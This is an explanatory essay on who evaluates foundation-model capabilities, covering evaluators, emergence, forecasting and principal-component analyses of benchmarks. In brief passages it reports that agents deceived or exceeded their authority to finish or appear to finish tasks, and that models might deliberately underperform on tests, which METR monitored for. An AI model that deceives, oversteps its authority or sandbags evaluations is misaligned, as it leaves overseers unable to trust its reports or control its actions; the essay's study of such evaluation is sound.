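# Who should evaluate the capabilities of foundation models, and how broad that evaluation should be

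## What capability evaluation is and who does it now

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad body of data, mostly text and computer code and often images, that people can adapt or instruct to do a wide range of tasks. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. Older machine-learning systems usually did one job, such as filtering spam, and their builders tested them on that job. A foundation model accepts almost any typed request, so its developers release it without knowing everything it can do. Capability evaluation is any systematic attempt to discover what else a model can do or to measure how well it does what it is known to do.

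Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and on what terms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how they test, fix and test again. If a model turns out to be very good at hacking or biology, developers may add safeguards that make it decline some requests from the general public.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is something a model can do under some reasonable input and set-up, whether or not it usually does it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it successfully. Testers see only performance and have to infer competence from it. This inference can be wrong, since a model may pass a test because its training data contained the answers, or fail because the tester worded the question badly.

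*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper about transferring abilities from one model to another, offers a formal definition. Take a model $M$, a distribution of questions $Q$, a distribution of prompts $P_M$ (the different ways of putting a question to that model), and a metric $m_\psi$ that scores the model's behaviour on question $q$ under prompt $p$. The model has the capability $\psi$ if its average score clears a baseline $\tau$:

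$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P_M}\left[m_\psi(M; q, p)\right] \geq \tau$$

The margin has to be significant and hold under small rewordings of the question and the prompt, so that one lucky answer does not count.

The result depends heavily on $P_M$, because the same model can average below $\tau$ with clumsy prompts and well above it with better ones. *The Master Key Hypothesis* therefore distinguishes a latent capability, which prompting or steering can bring out, from an absent one, which the model could acquire only through further training. Elicitation means bringing out latent capabilities through prompts, tools, worked examples or extra training. A model that gets a long calculation wrong when it must answer immediately may get it right when the tester lets it work step by step or gives it a calculator.

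Repeated success shows that a model has a capability, but failure shows only that these testers, with these prompts and tools, did not bring it out. The result therefore depends partly on what the testers know and think to try. A model might also deliberately underperform. When METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release, it used a second AI system to check the model's written reasoning for signs of this. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concludes that such underperformance was unlikely.

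A model's capabilities are what it can do, and its propensities are what it tends to do. A model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email but almost always refuse, or be able to check its own arithmetic but seldom do so. METR assessed the two separately when it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify, but did much worse on tasks that called for strategic judgement or stealth. On propensity, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or exceeded their authority in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. The evidence on propensity came largely from incidents, some of which the companies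 had reported privately, and METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks.

Those benchmarks are new. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that evaluators have mostly measured capabilities, and it attributes the lag in measuring propensities to the lack of a good formal model of them. Item response theory, which came out of educational testing, provides such a model for capability. In it, the chance of success on a question rises with the gap between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty, so more ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little. A financial assistant with an extreme aversion to risk gives poor advice, and so does one with no aversion at all. The paper therefore assigns each task an interval $[b_l, b_u]$ and predicts success when the model's level of the trait, $\theta$, falls inside it. A standard item response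 model is a special case.

The first rubrics for this method covered only four traits: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, which means giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) adds traits chosen by a team of AI researchers, psychometricians, psychologists and behavioural scientists. Researchers can use standing instructions to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3, then score its answers and estimate its position on that scale.

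A model's propensities can interfere with measuring its capabilities. A model that refuses every question about toxic chemicals scores zero on a test of toxic chemistry, even if it could have answered the questions correctly. Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities therefore often ask developers for a version with the safeguards switched off.

### Four ways of testing

The most common evaluation tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Anyone can use it to compare models on equal terms and repeat the comparison later. In MirrorCode, which METR built with the research group Epoch AI, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the source code. METR reported in June 2026 that agents could complete such tasks when they would take a person weeks. A benchmark can measure only what its makers thought to include. In *Inside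 the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complained that many evaluations leave out how often a model's code introduces security holes and how much its answers vary with the prompt. The second omission is a problem because the formal definition of a capability averages over prompts.

Preference voting lets users choose the tasks. On Chatbot Arena, a website that Berkeley researchers opened in 2023, visitors type any request, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The site turns these votes into a ranking, much as a chess federation turns game results into ratings. The method tests models on requests that no benchmark author would have written. But the votes record which answer people liked, and a voter who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one may well prefer the wrong one.

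In open-ended probing, experts explore a model without a fixed list of questions and follow up whatever looks interesting. Probing for harmful or unexpected behaviour is usually called red teaming. For its 2026 assessment, METR set agents eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Probing can find things that nobody had a test for, but its results are hard to compare across models and depend heavily on who does the probing.

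Trials of how much a model helps people, often called uplift studies, compare people's performance on the same kind of work with and without the model. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools. The tools dated from early that year, so the figure is no longer current. The design still matters because the programmers systematically overestimated how much the tools were helping them, according to METR's *Why donate?*, and a survey of them would have given the wrong answer. Such trials are slow, and a model can be out of date before the results are in.

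### Who does the testing

Developers are the first to test their own models, and they usually have the best access to them. When the leading laboratories release a model, they typically publish a "system card", a report that includes evaluation results. NPR found that companies can give little detail about how they reached those results.

Government institutes also evaluate models. The largest with a public budget is the UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which tests leading models before and after release. It says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI),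 until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets $10 million a year. That is about one-eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times the American one's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratios differ mostly because Transformer counts a loan that brings the American figure to about $15 million this year.

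Small non-profits do much of the testing that reaches the news. METR is the best known. Others include Apollo Research, Transluce and SecureBio, which tests models' biology capabilities. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* profiled it, and CNBC (2026) reported in October that it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Its funding has grown much faster than its staff. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom promotes legislation on independent verification, told NPR that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

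Commercial testers sell evaluation as a service or build benchmarks that help sell something else. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a start-up that tests models on tasks from particular industries, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and raised $40 million. Much larger firms have also entered the market, including Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for its clients, and Accenture, which has staff testing safeguards inside Anthropic. Scale AI, a San Francisco company, works with the American government centre. Their first joint benchmark, DualChem, is meant to help agencies judge the risk that models pose in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

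Academics invent many of the methods and often combine them. A newsletter item in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a "shadow evaluation" by Peter Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton and nine other institutions. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days to work, access to specialised processors and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had written the papers then judged whether the agents' work was publishable. These judges had spent months on those exact questions, and few testing organisations could have supplied such people from their own staff.

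The public also tests models, mostly without meaning to. Some people do so in an organised way, by voting for the responses they prefer on sites that compare models. Others find that a model can do something surprising, or cannot do something simple, and post about it.

### Independence, breadth and scale

People arguing about who should evaluate models tend to conflate three questions: whether the evaluator stands to gain or lose from the result (independence), how many fields, languages and kinds of user the evaluators' knowledge covers (breadth), and how many people and tests are involved (scale). An evaluator can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

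METR has strict funding rules but evaluates a narrow range of capabilities. It does not accept funding from AI companies, and it turns away donations from employees of the leading ones. Critics dispute how much distance this creates, since METR uses free model access from the companies and some of its staff have friends there. By its own description, its research has historically measured "what agents can do on a computer", from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. That focus is sensible for an organisation concerned with whether developers are on track to lose control of their systems, but its work is unlikely to show how well a model reads a chest X-ray or drafts a tenancy agreement in Portuguese. Neither stricter funding rules nor a hundred more hires with the same training would change that.

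METR also has too few people for the work it has chosen. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has had trouble hiring enough researchers despite the new money. When Anthropic agreed to give six METR researchers the access of an employee, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the arrangement but objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He objected only to the scale, not to the researchers' honesty or skill.

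The confusion between expertise and independence also appears in public debate. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives regard the existing evaluators as too close to the top companies. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that laboratory employees are well suited to evaluating models. That reply defends the evaluators' knowledge, but the objection was about their independence. It is hard to have both in machine learning, where almost everyone with the necessary skill has worked with, or for, a developer. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, "and that'll probably mean that their paths, their careers have crossed."

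The trade-off is much weaker outside machine learning. A pharmacist or a court interpreter can judge a model's work in their own field, and most of them have never worked for an AI company. They usually lack practice at elicitation, so their failure to get a model to do something is weaker evidence that it can't than a specialist's failure would be.

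## Why a small team cannot foresee what a model can do

The small groups that test models today consist mostly of machine-learning specialists. That would matter little if they could work out a model's abilities from its design, much as an engineer calculates the load a bridge can bear. In 2021 a large team at Stanford University published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the report that gave these models their name, and conceded in it that researchers did not clearly understand what the models were "even capable of". The argument against relying on small teams starts from that ignorance and has four premises:

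1. People can put any request to a foundation model, so no list exists of the tasks it might be able to do.
2. Nobody can read a model's specific capabilities off its design or its training loss, which measures how badly it predicts text.
3. Testers mostly find the capabilities they know how to ask for.
4. A small team knows few fields.

Therefore a small team will miss capabilities, including important ones.

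A small team has no complete list of tasks to test and cannot calculate a model's abilities in advance. It has to search for them, and its members search where they know to look. Researchers have disagreed most over whether a model's abilities are really so hard to predict from its design and loss.

### Requests without a list

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, is an early statement of the first half of this argument. It points out that a whole area of a large language model's competence can stay unknown until somebody enters a prompt that requires it, and that even after training, the model's creators and users may be unaware of most of its capabilities.

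One example is AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. Its makers further trained GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in 2020, on fantasy role-playing. Players found inputs that got the game to discuss any topic, which gave them back-door access to everything GPT-3 could do.

Ganguli and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict if a criminal defendant will reoffend, though they thought nobody should use the models for this. They used records of more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the risk scores that an algorithm called COMPAS had given those defendants. Earlier researchers had asked ordinary people to make the same predictions from short descriptions of the defendants. Ganguli and colleagues gave those descriptions to language models of increasing size. Accuracy and bias both rose with size. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable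 numbers inside a model), reached 63% accuracy, against 66% for COMPAS. COMPAS wrongly predicts reoffending 1.92 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. For the largest language model, the ratio was 1.5 when the description left out race and 2.21 when it included race.

Nobody had designed the model to do this, and it did it about as badly as a tool that courts knew. But finding the ability was not an accident, because journalists at ProPublica had already assembled the data and other researchers had written the question.

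Benchmarks also miss some ordinary work. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) identified six common uses of AI and found established benchmarks for only four. It reports that reviewing other people's work, which includes proofreading and commenting on structure, appears in 58.9% of high-frequency occupational tasks but had no dedicated test. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) write that most evaluations cover one domain each, so testers undercount abilities wherever no benchmark exists, and that there are too many combinations of domains and tasks to test them all.

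However, an unlimited number of possible requests does not imply that a model has unlimited abilities. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, but a tester needs only a sample of them to judge whether a model can add. Anwar and colleagues warn that testers may also count one capability twice, because a model may use it to pass two benchmarks that look quite different. If a few underlying abilities explained most scores, as some researchers believe, the lack of a complete list of what a model can do would matter much less.

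### Smooth averages and abrupt abilities

During training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The loss falls as the predictions improve. When developers increase model size, training data and computing power together, the loss falls along a predictable curve. These regularities, known as scaling laws, let a company estimate what a given improvement in loss will cost.

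Performance on a single task can change abruptly as a model grows, as in the published cases that Ganguli and colleagues collected. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. At 13 billion parameters the figure was 8%, and at 175 billion it was 80%. DeepMind's Gopher scored below 30% on a multiple-choice exam at every size under 6 billion parameters, when guessing would have earned 25%. At 280 billion it scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day because single days vary much more. Any one task is a tiny part of all the text a model learns to predict, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance hardly changes.

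*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

Developers with far more data describe the same difficulty. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The losses, also called log-perplexities, were measured on the company's own code. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Models below 0.8 had what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. He writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values. He expects more to appear between 0.68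 and 0.7, but does not know what they will be and adds that "we may not be testing for them today".

Loss also misses much of what happens after the first stage of training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and from the shift to models that reason before answering. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites similar evidence that models initially trained with about the same amount of computing perform very differently after different kinds of further training.

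Even models with the same design can end up with different abilities. Zhao and colleagues trained models of one size that differed only in their random starting values. On many tasks, some of the models succeeded reliably while others failed completely. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces sudden gains in ability to the point in training when a model learns the attention patterns (ways of connecting one token to earlier ones) that the task requires. The models in that paper had 14 million to 410 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than GPT-3. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to succeed, so chance may play a smaller part in the largest models.

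### The dispute over emergence

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose that a model with $N$ parameters gets each token right with probability

$$p_N = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right), \qquad c > 0,\ \alpha < 0$$

so that $p_N$ rises smoothly as the model grows. If the answer is $L$ tokens long and the scorer accepts only a perfect answer, accuracy is roughly $p_N^L$. A scorer who counted wrong tokens instead would expect about $L(1-p_N)$ of them. For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, the two methods give very different pictures of the same steady improvement:

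| Chance of getting each digit right | Answers entirely right | Wrong digits per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.65 | 12% | 1.75 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by the number of token edits needed to correct them, performance improved gradually instead of jumping. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. On BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from many contributors, they found that more than 92% of claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and one giving all-or-nothing credit on multiple-choice questions. They could also produce jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough metric.

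Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, reply that a smooth metric can measure the wrong thing. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On four-option questions whose correct answers are spread evenly across the options, a model that ignores the question and is always certain of option A averages 1.5. A model that ignores the question and gives each option 25% averages 0.75. The second model's score is twice as good, although neither model has learned anything about which answer goes with which question.

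According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a review of the dispute, Du and colleagues conclude that abilities appear when loss passes a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains under continuous metrics. They would therefore define emergence by loss instead of model size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also rejects the claim that the jumps disappear, and still finds them in tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script.

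Schaeffer and colleagues write that some earlier claims of emergent abilities look like products of the analysis, but that nothing in their paper rules out such abilities. Their best evidence concerns arithmetic, where the token-by-token account fits well. But an answer with four of five digits right is still wrong for someone who needs the sum, so the strict score is often the one that matters in use.

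An ability that grows gradually will still surprise a team that never measured it, so the case against small teams depends less on sudden jumps in ability than it first seems. Anwar and colleagues add that a smooth measure helps forecasters only if they can identify it beforehand, and that nobody has shown that one exists for every ability. They also describe how gradual improvements can produce a jump. If a task requires several skills at once, the chance of success is roughly the product of the chances for each skill, which can stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply, even if each chance rises slowly. Somebody who knew the component skills could forecast the climb, but for many of the abilities people care about, nobody has an accurate breakdown of those skills.

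### How far forecasting reaches

Forecasters have nevertheless done better than the early papers on emergence suggested. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) gathered 56,143 BIG-bench results from six model families and trained a small neural network to predict scores it had not seen. Its predictions explained more than 95% of the variation, and 86% in a harder test that held back every result for certain families on certain tasks. Tasks that Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent were only slightly harder to predict than the rest. Larger models, which are usually the ones testers worry about, were harder to predict than smaller ones.

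A model's loss can forecast its average benchmark scores. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plotted average scores on two groups of benchmarks against loss, and models of different sizes, trained with different data strategies, all fell on a single curve. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes earlier work in which abilities tracked loss more closely than they tracked model size.

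Researchers have also made progress in predicting individual skills. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that models from 410 million to 13 billion parameters acquire skills in a fairly stable order, even across model families and training data. Comparing the models' internal representations of tasks also made it possible to predict how performance on some combined tasks would develop, without scoring the models on those tasks. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), small models could barely copy a repeated random sequence after about a billion tokens of training, but an internal attention pattern that precedes copying was already at about ten times its baseline. By the next saved snapshot, copying ability had risen sharply. In four of the five model series, this pattern gave an earlier warning than the loss did.

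All of these forecasts start from a task that someone had already chosen. Ye and colleagues predicted scores on BIG-bench tasks for which they had results from other models. The copying forecast worked because earlier researchers had identified the mechanism behind copying. Premise 2 should therefore say only that researchers can often predict scores on tasks they have written down, and sometimes when a skill will appear, but cannot get the tasks themselves from a model's design or loss. The argument still holds with this narrower premise.

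### Abilities that users found after release

The GPT-3 paper of 2020 reported that the model failed at most simple multiplication problems. That July, according to the writer Gwern, who keeps extensive notes on language models, early customers and AI Dungeon players found that it could solve such problems if they set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through them step by step. According to one user's post from the period, *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, this took a lot of trial and error, and the user almost gave up several times. Academic groups later rediscovered the method under names such as "scratchpad" and "chain of thought".

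Andy Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the paper that made the method famous appeared 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, and he doubts that anyone can reliably evaluate a model's capabilities before release. Showing PaLM, a Google model much larger than GPT-3, worked examples with the steps written out raised its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 17.9% to 58.1%. Pachocki traces today's reasoning models to GPT-4's skill with the method.

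The case has two weaknesses. Staff at OpenAI may have known the trick privately, since developers don't publish everything they try. It is also hard to say whether a prompt that explains a procedure in full reveals an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one. Anwar and colleagues give a similar example, in which researchers took a model that could add and got it to multiply by spelling out the multiplication algorithm in the prompt.

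Chess is a clearer example. In September 2023 Grant Slatton (2023) reported that GPT-4 could not play it. Even with long instructions, descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning, the model lost badly to a chess program that looked only one move ahead. Then OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues a text instead of chatting. Slatton posted the same day that it played at about 1800 Elo, the level of a strong club player. It beat a program rated at 1700, lost respectably to one rated at 2000 and never attempted an illegal move.

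Nicholas Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, checked the finding that week. He gave the model the standard written record of a game and asked it to predict the next move, then connected it to a chess website so that people could play against it. It made no invalid moves in at least a few thousand. He also tested it on several thousand tactical puzzles, which he thought should be the hardest test for a program that does not look ahead. It solved some very difficult puzzles and missed some trivial ones. It did only half as well when he replaced the real moves leading to a position with implausible moves that led to the same position. Carlini wrote that he had no idea why the model had learned to play good chess.

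Someone at OpenAI who knew the training data might have thought to test for chess. Simon Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI paper of December 2023 disclosing that GPT-4's training data included chess games, all between players rated 1800 or higher, though GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct may have been trained on different data. The prompt format also mattered. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* set out to correct the belief that ChatGPT could not play, and estimated its strength at around 1000 Elo with a good prompt. Its author later added a note that the post was out of date and that the newer model reached 1800 to 2000.

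These cases show that testers outside the developer do discover model abilities, and that knowing an unusual way to ask can matter more than professional standing. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because we hear only about the abilities that somebody found. Both cases are also several years old.

### Methods that surprise their makers

A general test can produce results that its designer did not foresee. For more than a year, OpenAI's researchers routinely tested their models on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki writes that after they moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, it began to produce groundbreaking results, one after another. The researchers could catch this jump without predicting it because they kept asking questions that earlier models could not answer.

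Some researchers have tried to automate test writing. The system in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) instructs a language model to invent new tests and promises it a special reward for tests that could uncover surprising abilities or failures.

Such methods weaken premise 3, although each still tests a particular subject. Open mathematical problems revealed mathematical ability, and several of the people at OpenAI who watched the answers arrive had worked in mathematics and could understand them. The same test would not have revealed that a model could play chess or predict reoffending. The automated system also generates its tests within a domain that somebody specifies. Testers can therefore discover that a model does surprisingly well in a field they have chosen, but they are much less likely to discover an ability in a field they have not thought of.

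The remaining premise, that a small team knows few fields, is true of most existing teams but need not be true of every small team. Six people trained in six disciplines know more fields than sixty software engineers, and a team can bring in outside experts for a month. Ganguli and colleagues recommended giving academic and public researchers the computing resources to study large models, partly because these researchers can draw on more varied expertise than private companies can. How many more capabilities a larger or more varied team would find has to be calculated, and the answer depends on how rare the capabilities are.

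### Why failing to find a capability does not prove its absence

Reliable success in one reasonable set-up establishes a capability, but only failure in all of them would establish its absence. If $S$ is the set of all reasonable set-ups and $\tau$ is the passing score, then

$$\text{present: } \exists\, s \in S \text{ with } \text{score}(M,s) \geq \tau \qquad\qquad \text{absent: } \forall\, s \in S,\ \text{score}(M,s) < \tau$$

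A thousand failures cover a thousand members of $S$, and nobody knows how many there are.

Suppose a fraction $f$ of the prompts that a tester might write would elicit a capability. The chance that $n$ of these prompts, chosen at random, all fail is $(1-f)^n$, so after 300 failures in a row the tester can be about 95% confident that $f$ is below 1%. But this bound applies only to the kind of prompts this tester writes. If it never occurs to the tester to stage a dialogue with a fictional character, $f$ may be close to zero for that tester and much higher for an AI Dungeon player.

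A model that has a capability may still fail a test because it refuses or misreads what the tester wants. Anwar and colleagues note that a benchmark score cannot distinguish either case from a real lack of the capability. Better prompts and further training on the task can separate the cases to some extent, and Anwar and colleagues accept that both often reveal new capabilities, but neither can rigorously establish that a capability is missing. They list how to prove this without testing a model on every possible input as an open research question.

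If specialists in a subject spend weeks trying to get a model to do something and fail, that is much better evidence that it can't than an afternoon of failed prompts, provided they had good tools, the safeguards were off and they could train the model further. Some inabilities are practically certain because the model cannot receive the input. A model that accepts only text, for example, cannot look at a photograph. But tools change after release. Anwar and colleagues point out that a model working with memory, software or other models can do things that it cannot do alone, which makes it unclear how much of the ability belongs to the model. A developer's report that its tests found no dangerous capability therefore applies only to the tests and tools used at the time.

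### What the argument does not show

The premises support the claim that a small team will miss capabilities, but they do not show that a larger group would find the ones that matter. Ten thousand people who use a model to write emails will explore much the same capabilities as a hundred who do. Someone also has to recognise a new capability and report it. Enthusiasts widely discussed step-by-step prompting in 2020, yet academic groups later rediscovered it several times, so adding testers without giving them a way to report what they found would have helped less than one might think.

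The phrase "including important ones" in the conclusion is justified only if important abilities often lie outside the fields a small team knows. Step-by-step reasoning is a good example for the argument because it changed how companies build models. Chess is a poor example because computers have beaten the best human players for decades, and knowing that a language model could play at club level would not have changed any of OpenAI's release decisions. If the abilities serious enough to stop a release fall mainly in a few known subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity, a small team with the right specialists could cover most of them, and the gaps it left elsewhere would do little harm.

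How much a gap in an evaluation matters depends on the evaluation's purpose. A hospital choosing software cares whether a model can read scans and summarise notes, and it may not matter to the hospital if the evaluation misses an ability to hack. A government deciding whether a model is safe to publish cares more about the hacking. In both cases testing takes money and expert time, so searching for abilities that nobody would use or misuse leaves less time to test those that somebody would.

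## Do a few underlying abilities make broad testing unnecessary?

Benchmark scores suggest that a model's abilities are fewer and more closely related than they would have to be for the argument against small teams to hold. A model that beats its rivals on graduate-level science questions usually beats them at coding and mathematics too, so a few of its scores are often enough to guess the rest. If a few underlying abilities lie behind nearly everything a model does, a small team can measure those few. This objection to broad evaluation has more data behind it than any other.

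### Describing a model with one or two numbers

Researchers often test this idea with principal component analysis, which shows how few numbers per model are needed to reproduce a whole table of scores. The made-up table below gives four models' percentage scores on three tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 70 |
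| D | 90 | 90 | 70 |

An analyst first subtracts each test's average (50 for mathematics, 60 for coding, 50 for history), which leaves only the differences between models. The analyst then finds the one number per model that accounts for as much of these differences as possible. In this table, that number is the model's overall level: −30 for A, −10 for B, +10 for C and +30 for D. Adding it to each test's average roughly reproduces the table and accounts for 88% of the variance (the sum of the squared differences from the test averages). Statisticians call this overall level the first component.

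The second component accounts for the remaining 12%. Models A and D do better in mathematics than their overall level suggests and worse in history, and B and C do the reverse. Let $g_m$ be a model's overall level and $l_m$ its lean towards mathematics (+10 for A and D, −10 for B and C). Let $v_t$ be 1 for mathematics, 0 for coding and −1 for history. Then

$$\text{score}_{m,t} = \text{average}_t + g_m + l_m v_t$$

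reproduces every score exactly. Now suppose a new model scores 70 in mathematics and 80 in coding. The coding score puts $g$ at +20, the mathematics score then puts $l$ at 0, and the formula predicts 70 in history. Nobody has to run the history test.

Real tables are noisier and never fit exactly. Some researchers prefer factor analysis, a closely related method meant to separate what the tests have in common from what is specific to each one.

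### How well a few tests predict the rest

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied factor analysis to the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language-model tests. Three factors, which they interpret as comprehension, reasoning and core language modelling (predicting the next word), explained 82% of the variance. The statistical fit was somewhat poor, as expected with so few models, but a second method better suited to small samples also found three factors. They suggest that benchmark makers could concentrate on tasks that draw on each broad ability. They also found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, so training can raise one ability while lowering another.

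In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied 77 base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They used eight well-known benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and similar skills. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three explained about 97%. Using such components, and fitting only models weaker than GPT-3.5, the researchers accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent. They caution that this type of analysis depends heavily on the choice of models and benchmarks.

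The best-known attempt to measure capability on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI now calculates from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which uses models tested on several benchmarks to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A model gets a higher index if it does better on harder benchmarks. When the index had 39 benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reported that this single number matched models' actual scores very well. In a principal component analysis of the same data, the first component explained about half the variance. That is much less than Ruan and colleagues found, but Epoch's tests were more varied and it had to estimate many missing scores. The second component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good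 at agentic tasks and poor at vision and mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness".

Models tend to rank fairly similarly even on benchmarks that test different subjects. Epoch AI also calculated how closely models' rankings match between pairs of benchmarks, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

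In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Microsoft researchers Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) turn this regularity into practical advice. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though fewer than a quarter of the possible scores existed. They then hid some of these scores and tried to predict them, which worked best with two components. A model's scores on five benchmarks were enough to predict the rest with a median error of 3.93 percentage points. The five are two sets of very hard academic questions, a broad knowledge test, a competitive programming rating and a set of abstract puzzles.

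That figure makes the method look a little better than it is, because they picked the five using the same table and counted the five known scores as errors of zero. In a stricter test on 27 models, they predicted each model's scores using only models released before it and five of its own scores. The error for the median model was 4.83 points. In a separate check, when two models' real scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the predictions ranked them correctly 92% of the time.

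These results are impressive, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos report medians because a few large misses would dominate an average. Someone looking for unexpected abilities would want to see those misses. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also don't claim that predictable benchmarks are unnecessary. Running such a benchmark can still show where a model fails, or whether it saw the test questions during training.

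The same pattern appears inside a single exam. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) analysed 29 models' answers to the text-only multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from specialists in many fields. Among the four subjects with enough questions, the correlation between models' ability in the subject and their overall ability was 0.87 for computer science, 0.87 for biology and medicine, 0.86 for humanities and social science, and 0.81 for mathematics. Adding seven models that had left more questions unanswered lowered the figure for humanities and social science to 0.645.

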